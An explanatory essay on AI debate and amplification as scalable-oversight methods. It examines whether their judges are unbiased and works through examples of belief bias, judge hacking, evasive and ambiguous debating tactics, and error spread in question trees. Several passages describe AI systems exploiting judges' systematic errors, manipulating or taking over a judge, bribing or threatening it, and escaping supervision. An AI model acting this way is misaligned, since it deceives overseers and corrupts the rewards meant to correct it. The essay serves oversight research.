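# The unbiased judge in AI debate and amplification

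## Debate, amplification and the judge they rely on

Debate and amplification are two methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge decides which of them is right. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, answers those with the help of an AI system, and combines the results. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced amplification. Both papers came from work at OpenAI. Both methods help a weak supervisor oversee harder work, but they still rely on a judge, which may be a person, a panel or another AI model. Much of the case for either method depends on that judge being unbiased.

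To train an AI system, developers need a way to tell good work from bad. In Go the rules provide one, and for many everyday tasks a person can look at the result. Other tasks are harder to judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Christiano and colleagues considered larger tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a big computer network. No single person can take in enough of such a task to judge how well a system is doing it, and the effects of an economic policy take years to appear. Methods that let a weaker supervisor evaluate a more capable system are called scalable oversight. Without such a method, the supervisor can still approve or disapprove of the work, but the approval carries little information. *Automated alignment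 is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that human approval does not indicate correctness on the vaguer parts of that work, which people find hard to supervise.

A wrong verdict does more harm in training than in ordinary use. When a judge only advises a reader, a mistake misleads that reader. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. If the judge consistently makes the same mistake, the system can earn reward from it and will gradually learn to exploit it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which may be a fair proxy for benefit to society until a system maximises it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger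 and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a small case from Atari games, in which an agent raised its score on a frozen, learned reward model while its real game score collapsed.

### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a judge who wants to know where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali, and they then take turns making short statements. The judge would first choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The debater for Alaska points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and that neither debater expects to overturn, or until it reaches a fixed limit. The debaters pursue only the line of argument that decides the choice, so a short exchange can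 stand in for a very large number of possible arguments.

The judge's verdict then determines the debaters' rewards. In the original game, one debater's gain is the other's loss. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a graded version in which a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. A simple rule with this property sets each debater's reward to the judge's confidence in its answer minus one half, which gives +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Because the reward depends only on the judge's confidence, it tracks the truth only as well as the judge does. Irving and colleagues still expect honesty to win because, they claim, lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its opening answer.

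To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to persuade the judge of one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, a judge who always believes it will be right half of the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both protocols with people judging claims about little-known technologies. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change and was close to what simple trust would produce. Because the two groups started at different accuracies, the figures are stronger evidence that debate helped than of the exact difference between the protocols. *Debate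 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies the same comparison to training. It uses the verdict as a reward label for a stronger model's answer and tests whether debate yields better labels than consultancy or the answer alone.

### One step of amplification

In amplification, a person (H) answers a question with help from copies of an AI model (X), which do not compete with each other. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in implementing a design described in a hundred-page document. Without reading the whole document, H asks a subquestion, such as which parts of the design nobody has tried before, and a copy of X answers it. H uses that answer to choose the next subquestion and, after a fixed number of subquestions, writes an answer to the original question. The developers then train X to produce H's final answer without the intermediate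 steps. This makes X a slightly better assistant, so H can use copies of the improved X to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

An untrained X answers at random, so it first learns to copy H's answers to leaf questions, which are small enough for H to answer directly. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of a very large team of copies of H. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices of subquestion and H's final answers, and generates X's training data.

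H is the judge in this method. The judge of a debate rules once on a whole exchange, whereas H's judgement enters at every leaf question, every choice of subquestion and every combination of answers, and the method has no other standard for a good answer. X learns by imitation, so it gains nothing by persuading H. That may change, because Christiano and colleagues suspect that many applications would derive a reward function from the combined system and train X to maximise it. X would then gain from H's mistakes, much as a debater does.

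Recursive reward modelling, a closely related method, uses rewards from the start. People train one AI system on their feedback, then use it to help them evaluate the work of the next, more capable one. In an example from Leike and colleagues, assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar help a person score a system that writes novels.

### Three demands on an unbiased judge

An unbiased judge is one whose errors do not systematically favour one side for reasons unrelated to correctness. Such a judge can still make many mistakes. The definition has three requirements, and a judge can meet one while failing another.

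One requirement is that the judge start without a leaning. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, because people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits their beliefs. Carro and colleagues designed their experiment around such beliefs. A person who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will readily accept that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and will resist the true claim that it constrained an existing market. This leaning gives one debater an advantage, even though neither debater caused it.

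The judge should also be unmoved by presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge one debate each about a detective story. In most of the debates, an AI model had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit anchoring (the pull of whatever comes first) or to add fallacies, jargon or length. The rewritten side was sometimes the truthful one, which accused the real culprit, and sometimes the other. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so this figure applies to rhetoric selected for its effect. People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a single speaking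 order, so differences in difficulty between the stories could explain some of that gap.

AI judges are open to a similar influence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), attaching plausible explanations to wrong answers lowered 14 AI judges' rejection rate for those answers by about 13 points on average. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain justifications. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were attached.

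The remaining demand, and probably the hardest, is that the judge stay reliable while debaters search for its weaknesses. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues separates this demand from the other two because it involved no rhetoric and no convictions. Their judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, its errors were scattered over many pairs of digits. Then two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Debate raised the judge's overall accuracy, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on eights and nines, with a 5 passing easily for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. A test on random pixels would have given little warning of this pattern. Irving and colleagues attributed it to a rule that let debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so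 an honest debater could not point to the black space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It also happens outside toy games. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), AI systems trained by Google DeepMind learned to do it when they had a single AI judge and no opponent.

A judge who met all three demands could still lack the ability to judge well. Irving and colleagues warn that even unbiased people may not be sophisticated enough to get honest answers to complex questions from a debate, such as those that require weighing many lines of evidence together. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise list biased judgement and verification limited by expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

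### Two judges with the same score

Repeating a judgement enough times averages out a judge's random errors, but not systematic errors, which recur on certain kinds of question or argument. Bowman raised the possibility that, however much training they get, human judges will keep a "systematically high error rate" on some topics or types of argument. He thought the evidence on this was still thin.

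Two judges can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose they decide the same 100 debates and each gets 80 right. The false side writes more than the true side in 20 of the debates, and the true side writes more in the other 80. One judge is erratic, and the 20 mistakes could fall in any of the debates. The other is swayed by length and errs in exactly the 20 debates where the false side wrote more.

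If the erratic judge reads each debate three times, makes independent errors each time, and goes by the majority, the chance of a correct verdict is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. The length-swayed judge makes the same 20 mistakes at every reading, so taking the majority doesn't correct them.

Suppose the verdicts are now used as rewards to train the debaters. Before the erratic judge, a debater with the false answer wins one debate in five however much it writes, so extra words don't help it win, and the true answer still wins four times as often. Before the judge swayed by length, the same debater has won exactly the debates in which it wrote more, so training will lengthen its speeches. The debater with the true answer has the same incentive, since it has lost only when its opponent wrote more. If both end up writing as much as they can and each writes more in half of the debates,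 the judge is right in 50 of 100, no better than chance. If inventing detail is easier than finding it, and the false side always writes more, the judge is right in none.

| Correct verdicts in 100 debates | Erratic judge | Length-swayed judge |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 |
| At the start, majority of three readings | about 90 | 80 |
| After training, each side longer half of the time | 80 | 50 |
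| After training, false side always longer | 80 | 0 |

In both trained cases, someone could predict every verdict of the length-swayed judge by counting words, without reading an argument. This was already true of the first 100 debates. The judge got 80 of them right because the true side tended to write more, so its score measured how often that happened rather than the judge's skill.

Real biases are weaker than this invented one. Liu and colleagues estimated that extra length shifted verdicts by 11.1 points, but that result was not statistically significant on its own, and the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason. A partial bias still steers training, because the same small advantage recurs across thousands of debates while chance errors cancel out. Adding judges doesn't help much if they share the same biases and errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models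 as judges of whether answers were correct. Its best jury of three reached 89.61% accuracy, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Three judges at 89.55% with independent errors would reach about 97%.

An accuracy score measured before training therefore cannot show that a judge is fit to supply the rewards. The judge must start unbiased, be unaffected by presentation, and stay reliable when debaters search for weaknesses. For both debate and amplification, the question is which of these three requirements the method itself ensures and which it assumes.

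## The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They thought only experiments could establish whether this holds in a given setting, and did not present it as a theorem. They gave a three-step argument for expecting it to hold.

In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's errors. The debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater that expects its opponent to expose a false answer does better to open with a true one. The argument requires debaters of similar strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would therefore have the same AI model play both sides.

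The next step in the argument is that a false case has a weak point somewhere. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, gives an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To defend the total, the debater has to break it into parts, such as five primes up to 10 and four above. The parts must add up to nine, so at least one of them is wrong, and the honest debater objects to the five. The dishonest debater then has to break up the five, and claims two primes between 5 and 10.

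At that point the judge only has to recognise the error, which is the last step of the argument. Someone who could not have counted the primes up to a very large number can still check that 7 is the only prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Irving and colleagues compare this judge to a Go novice, who cannot tell a good move from a bad one but can count the score when two experts have finished playing.

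Irving and colleagues also tried the idea on photographs. Two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal one pixel. If the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the liar might say the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, and they found it extremely difficult to lie. They played the game only informally, though, and warned that success with cats and dogs would be little evidence of how debate handles complex moral questions.

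"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The honest debater won only 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, who could then change its story during the game. This suggests that a lie is easier to refute when the liar has to commit to it.

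### Where the judge's impartiality enters

The argument depends on an impartial judge at its last step, when the honest debater has shown the error and the judge has to recognise it. The first step depends on one too, since a debater looks for errors only because it expects the verdict to reward it for exposing them. If the judge is convinced that there are two primes between 5 and 10 and will not check, a debater gains nothing by objecting. Both debaters would then learn in training to stop making the objection, and eventually to open with the false total themselves.

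Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their theoretical analysis treated judges as "limited but free of error", and they were less sure about human judges. A debate follows a single line of argument, so an honest reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They thought that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability would limit what debate can achieve, but they left open whether people are above that threshold.

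Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies in case people judge badly. Developers could take a majority vote among judges, give better judges more weight, train judges, or word the instructions so that they ask what is known rather than what the judge believes. They could also identify the questions that people judge badly and leave those out. Voting removes only random errors, not biases that judges share. Irving and colleagues proposed two ways to identify better judges. One is to measure how often they agree with the majority, but giving more weight to judges chosen this way could make a shared bias worse. The other is an independent test of reasoning, which does not have this problem.

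Irving and colleagues expected skilled debaters to learn ways of influencing the judge's belief bias. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They gave no evidence on which is easier.

A judge can also mishandle a refutation without having any prior belief about the question. Under the rules Irving and colleagues intended, one exposed flaw is enough to lose. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, and its opponent shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge should rule against that debater but may still believe the moving point. Honest debaters also make errors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) treats the 2018 claim as a hypothesis about optimal debaters and reports that even strong human debaters sometimes misread the text they were debating. A judge who punishes every false statement will therefore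 sometimes punish the side with the right answer.

### A fair judge with limited attention

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate to find out when the truth wins. In their model, a world w is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. The true answer to a question is the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the world, but the judge knows only how probable each possible world is.

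The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing N features each. They do this truthfully because the judge could check a feature and penalise a lie. After 2N features, the judge runs out of patience and forms a belief f̂, the expected value of f given the features revealed. The first debater's reward is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second debater's is the negative of that, so each wants f̂ to be close to its own answer. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always brings this error to zero.

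The truth provably wins whenever the answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. Suppose that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each debater has three turns, and the question is whether features 1 to 3 are all 1. In this example they are, so the true answer is 1. The judge's belief starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1 as the honest debater reveals the three features. An opponent that answered 0 can reveal only irrelevant features, and the honest debater's reward is |1 − 0| − |1 − 1| = 1.

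Now suppose the question covers six features, again all equal to 1, and each debater still has three turns. The judge's belief starts at 1/64, and the honest debater can raise it only to 1/8. The debater that answered 0 now wins, with a reward of |1/8 − 1| − |1/8 − 0| = 3/4. It doesn't have to prove anything, as long as it avoids helping the honest debater. If both debaters choose their answers optimally, they will both answer 1/8, which is 7/8 away from the truth.

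Kovařík and Carey show that the error can reach its maximum of 1 even when each debater has only one turn fewer than the number of features that determine the answer. In another example, the question is whether the number of ones among four features is odd, and each debater has three turns. Either debater can hold the judge's belief at 1/2 by withholding its share of the features, so both answer 1/2 and are wrong by 1/2 in every world. In a third example, the dishonest debater stalls by using one turn to raise an unlikely problem that the honest debater needs several turns to explain away.

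This judge starts with unbiased beliefs and updates them correctly on each feature, yet the debater giving the false answer can still win. An impartial judge is therefore not enough to make the 2018 claim true. The judge's one flaw is that it ignores why a debater chose to reveal a particular feature. In the six-feature debate, the debater that answered 0 could have won outright by revealing a single feature with the value 0, but it did not do so in any of its three turns. A judge who noticed this would infer that no such feature existed and give the right verdict.

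Kovařík and Carey suggest representing a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, and leave the analysis to future work. Their formulas already show that this bias makes no difference if the honest debater can reveal every relevant feature, because the judge then ends at the truth. Otherwise, the bias can decide the verdict. Suppose the question covers four features, all of them 1, and the honest debater reveals three. A fair judge ends at 1/2, which is a tie between the answers 1 and 0. Given the same evidence, a judge who thinks each feature has a 90% chance of being 1 ends at 0.9, and the true answer wins by 0.8. A judge who puts the chance at 10% ends at 0.1, and the true answer loses by 0.8.

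Many practical questions require weighing pros and cons, and a longer debate about them may not remove any of the judge's bias. Kovařík and Carey model the pros and cons as independent pieces of evidence about something that nobody reveals directly. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. Evidence that moves a fair judge from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, so it moves a judge who wrongly starts at 20% only to 50%. The biased judge's odds stay at a quarter of the fair judge's, however many more arguments both hear.

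The model also implies that if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a great deal, the debate is probably far from the truth. Little or no change is only weak evidence that the debate is accurate, since the six-feature debate has the same result in either order and is wrong by 7/8.

### Dishonest tactics in debates between people

No known formula describes how real people judge debates. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that only experiments can resolve the uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias. They proposed having people play the debaters, so that researchers could study the judges without waiting for AI systems that could debate in ordinary language. They thought simple tasks such as video games might not reveal the problems, because some failures of judgement may appear only when people discuss questions about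 values in natural language. Researchers would therefore need to measure how well people judge before relying on debate.

Barnes and colleagues describe debates of this kind that an OpenAI team ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but mislead most people. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer against another who defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

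The early free-text debates did not work reliably. The team first hired judges through an online marketplace and suspected that they were rushing. It then switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still failed too often, so carelessness was not the main cause.

Dishonest debaters used several tactics to keep the judge from focusing on the flaw. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. They also tried to set the framework for the problem. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in the wrong way and then make only true statements within that framework, which left the honest debater attacking someone else's account instead of giving its own. These tactics could work on a judge with no prejudice.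 The flaw existed, consistent with the 2018 argument that there must be one, but the honest debater could not get the judge to look at it.

The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge then ruled on the narrow claim that remained.

Under stricter rules, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept, so a dishonest debater could decide afterwards what its words had meant. One argued that an iceberg floating in a full tub settles deeper once its trapped air escapes, so its displacement (the water it pushes aside) grows and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice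 and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning its opponent was not attacking. The judge could not simply rule against ambiguous arguments, because honest debaters cannot avoid ambiguity either.

### Cross-examination

To stop this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen what came later, so it cannot adapt its answer to the current line of attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge doesn't need to follow it unless a debater quotes an answer.

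In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. A debater can ask the same question roughly ten times and quote whichever answer it likes, so an opponent whose answers vary will probably contradict itself. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal. The prime-number debate has a similar ambiguity, because there are two primes "between 5 and 10" if the range includes 5. A dishonest debater that chooses this meaning has counted 5 twice.

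AI systems can be copied but people cannot, so the team had to imitate the procedure. In one version, a debater who thought the other had changed their meaning could replay the debate from the earlier round. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. The team had not yet tried a second version with two people on each side. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They had chosen to find and fix failures quickly instead of comparing accuracy statistically with a baseline, so their work is better evidence that the tactics exist than that cross-examination works. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes these experiments as small and aimed at the limits of optimal debate.

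Cross-examination makes the judge's task easier, because comparing two contradictory quotations is simpler than following a shift of meaning through several rounds. But a judge who favours the dishonest side may still excuse the contradiction instead of treating it as decisive. Barnes and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Convincing evidence of a lie then settled the debate, and anything both debaters accepted counted as true. The assumption may be false, but they defended it on the grounds that honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half of the time, however the judge decides between two liars. They also warned that such a judge might not reward a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest, which would make honesty hard to learn by gradual improvement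 in training.

The procedure also fails when neither debater can find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and traces it to Barnes and Christiano. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original theory avoided the problem by assuming that an honest debater could carry out exponentially long computations.

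### An attack that disables the judge

A refutation helps only if the judge can still assess it. Suppose a message could take over a judge the way malicious data can take over a faulty computer program, making it follow the attacker's instructions instead of doing its job. The judge would then be unable to assess even a perfect reply from the opponent. Such a message need not be a lie, so the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie does not rule it out. Debate also requires the assumption that exposing an attack on the judge is easier than carrying one out, and that the exposure comes in time.

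Less exotic attacks would have the same effect. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, which work if the judge believes the debater can deliver on them, even if it can't. Irving and colleagues add an attack on the software that runs the debate, which could let both debaters win every time.

Irving and colleagues thought it unlikely that one short sentence could take over a person's mind. If statements are short, an attack needs several of them, and the opponent can win by pointing out the attack. They also expected early attacks to leave traces, such as a debater suddenly starting to win whenever it speaks first. They conceded that looking for such traces would not catch a system whose first successful attack also frees it from supervision.

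Later experiments revealed a drawback of short statements, because the 250-character limit let dishonest debaters shift the meaning of their words. A longer limit gives an honest debater room to be precise, but it also gives an attacker more room. The argument about how a person reacts to a single sentence also doesn't carry over easily to training. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed that AI models trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates. A debater would then face the same model again and again, and training would reinforce any phrase that happened to work on it.

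The objection is strongest as a point of logic, because nothing in the 2018 argument excludes such an attack. It has much less support as a prediction about people reading short texts. In the OpenAI debates, dishonest debaters succeeded through evasion and ambiguity, while the judges remained able to think freely. These ordinary tactics are also easier to study. Researchers could tell one side to manipulate the judge and the other to expose the manipulation, then count how often the exposure succeeds. Such an experiment could measure resistance to known forms of manipulation but could not rule out an attack that no one had thought of.

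Defenders of debate say that the method doesn't require honesty from the systems it supervises, because the debaters only have to want to win and only the judge has to want the truth. That is a reasonable assumption about a human judge with no stake in the result. But wanting the truth doesn't protect a judge from a message that works by getting around what the judge wants. The failures described above arose in judges who wanted the truth. People with belief bias still misjudged the argument, and the physics judges still lost track of the objections.

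When the judge is an AI, even the judge's motive is in doubt. Developers could judge each new, more capable model with an earlier one they already trust. Any flaw in the earlier model might pass to its successor and grow with each generation. The chain could also improve if each stronger model is better at finding situations in which the next would go wrong. The outcome depends on how well developers can check the first judge, which they cannot do by holding a debate before that same judge.

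## Amplification and the spread of human error through a tree of questions

Amplification relies on many small judgements, in the hope that people get small questions right more often than large ones. But each answer feeds into the one above it, so a mistake at the bottom of the tree can make the final answer wrong.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost then splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and each of these splits again. The person also has to decide how much money reliability is worth, so combining the answers requires value judgements as well as facts.

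Nobody builds the whole tree during training, because each new version of the model has already learned to do the work of the lower levels. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The gain can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their answers.

Christiano and colleagues used a short program in place of a person on five algorithmic tasks, so they did not test this assumption with people. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must find where an item lands after k steps. The program asks where the item lands after half as many steps, then asks where the item at that position lands after the other half. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program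 for each task. Accuracy fell slightly with depth, because a combined answer is right only if several answers below it are right. The program also received the correct answer immediately whenever it asked for a single fact, so these experiments contained no errors of judgement at the leaves.

### A tree of people consulting people

In 2016 Christiano described the ideal that this training is meant to approach. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement.

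The ideal assumes that Hugh can find useful subquestions, answer the leaf questions correctly, weigh the answers that come back and cooperate honestly with his copies, all in limited time and without seeing the whole problem. Christiano once guessed that ten levels, with each person asking ten subquestions and working for a day, might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree has ten billion leaves, which represent about 27 million person-years of work. He added that most people were less optimistic, and one sceptic replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

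Every person in Christiano's tree is a copy of Hugh, so they all get wrong whatever Hugh reliably gets wrong. In a large organisation, by contrast, employees have different blind spots and can sometimes correct one another.

### The arithmetic of 81 leaves

Suppose each question splits into three, for four levels. The tree then has 3⁴ = 81 leaf questions. If Hugh answers each one wrongly 1% of the time, and his errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99⁸¹, or about 56%. The tree also has 40 places above the leaves where someone combines answers. If those steps fail 1% of the time as well, the chance of an error somewhere rises to about 70%.

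Repetition helps a great deal when the errors are random. If three copies answer each leaf question independently and the majority answer is used, a leaf is wrong only if at least two copies err. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of any error across 81 leaves falls to about 2.4%, but this requires 243 answers instead of 81.

That figure holds only if the three copies err independently. If the 1% consists of questions that Hugh always gets wrong, all three copies give the same wrong answer and the chance of an error stays at 56%. Real judges presumably fall between these two cases. Suppose that 0.5% of leaf questions mislead every copy, and that each copy errs at random on 0.5% of the rest. A majority vote of three then leaves a 34% chance of an error, and adding more votes cannot bring it below 33%.

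| Errors at the leaves | One answer each | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 56% | 2.4% | close to 0 |
| Half random, half shared | 56% | 34% | 33% |
| All shared | 56% | 56% | 56% |

An error at a leaf usually spoils the final answer in a proof or an exact count, but a person weighing many considerations may reach the right conclusion with one of them wrong. In this second kind of task, bias is more damaging than random error because biased errors point the same way. Suppose the cost of the transit system is the sum of 81 items. Hugh's estimate of each item has a typical random error of $100,000, and he also underestimates every item by $20,000. The random errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √81 × $100,000, or $900,000, in the total, while the bias adds up to $1.62 million. Averaging three estimates per item reduces the random part to about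 $520,000 but doesn't change the bias.

The table also assumes that misleading questions are spread evenly. In practice the leaves of one tree concern one subject, and a prejudice about that subject could affect most of them. If Hugh's errors all fell in one subject out of a hundred, 99 trees in a hundred would contain no errors and the remaining one would have errors in almost every leaf. His average record would look excellent, but a system trained to earn his approval would have an incentive to steer towards the subject he gets wrong.

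### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed separate methods for handling random lapses and recurring failures. "Reliability amplification" deals with the lapses. Three copies of an agent discuss a problem, and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy goes wrong with a small probability ε, the probability that two go wrong together is about 3ε². The group can therefore come close to that error rate if two sound copies can always outvote a faulty one.

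However, the sound copies have to be able to recognise a good answer, which is harder with open-ended questions than in an ordinary majority vote. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. Three sound copies will probably propose three different answers. If they cannot tell that the others' answers are good too, voting leaves the chance of a bad result at 1%. The copies also have to be about equally able, since a faulty copy much cleverer than the others could win them over. Arguing also takes time away from work on the question itself.

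Reliability amplification has to reduce errors faster than amplification adds them. If a combined answer depends on ten copies, its error rate is roughly ten times that of one copy. Starting from 0.1%, one round of amplification raises the error to 1%, and an ideal vote among three such groups lowers it to 0.03%. Starting from 1%, the error rises to 10% and the vote lowers it only to 2.8%, so the error grows with each further round. On these assumptions, the error shrinks only if it starts below about a third of one per cent.

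Even that calculation assumes that ε is the same for every question. Voting makes a judge more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions the judge usually gets right. If Hugh gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three copies gets it wrong 65% of the time.

### Security amplification

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* addresses failures that recur across copies of the same person. He calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes a person stop cooperating honestly, as a clever argument for sabotage might. An argument that persuades one person to commit sabotage would also persuade ten copies of that person. He proposes arranging the work so that nobody sees the whole argument.

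He imagines, for instance, a person who fails when they read one particular phrase. The group could hand out the sentence one word at a time, and other members could work out its meaning from reports about the words, so that nobody reads the phrase itself. In general, the group splits a complicated input until it reaches questions too simple to split further. If the simplest attack is more complicated than those questions, every piece is safe to read. Groups made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

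The argument needs a measure of complexity. Christiano suggests k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, picking questions at random, would come up with Q. Half the time, this person picks a larger question and takes one of its subquestions. "When did it happen?" is simple by this measure because it comes up in many inquiries, such as whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or followed from the Spanish flu. If a question has 16 subquestions, the person reaches each one from it with probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. A subquestion is then sure to count as simpler only if it discards about five bits of information about its parent, since 2⁵ = 32. Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition and hoped for a better one.

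People could test whether the simplest questions are safe. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. Deliberately looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. A search equivalent to 100 million (10⁸) random questions therefore seemed feasible to him, and he said he would be surprised if it found an attack on a careful person. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack, but fairly unsafe relying on the same for 10³⁰.

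The test works better for attacks than for bias, because an observer can notice the odd behavior of a person who stops cooperating. A biased person keeps cooperating in good faith but gives a wrong answer, which testers can detect only if they already know the right one. Bias also doesn't require a complicated input. Someone convinced that supersonic airliners never existed will misjudge even a one-line question about them, and splitting that question won't make the error less likely.

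Splitting also makes the group less capable. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this and describes an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. He leaves open whether enough of these overseers, working together, could still solve hard problems. He also concedes that a group of honest members may not be honest as a whole. If one member works out what the user wants and another asks which behaviour best achieves it, together they might build a single-minded optimiser that nobody intended.

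In 2018 MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky of Christiano's whole approach. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's replies to one difficulty tended to make others worse, and he could see no set-up in which everything worked at once. The size of the pieces is a fair example, because small pieces protect the person from attack but lose context that good judgement often needs.

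### Two questions about the full tree

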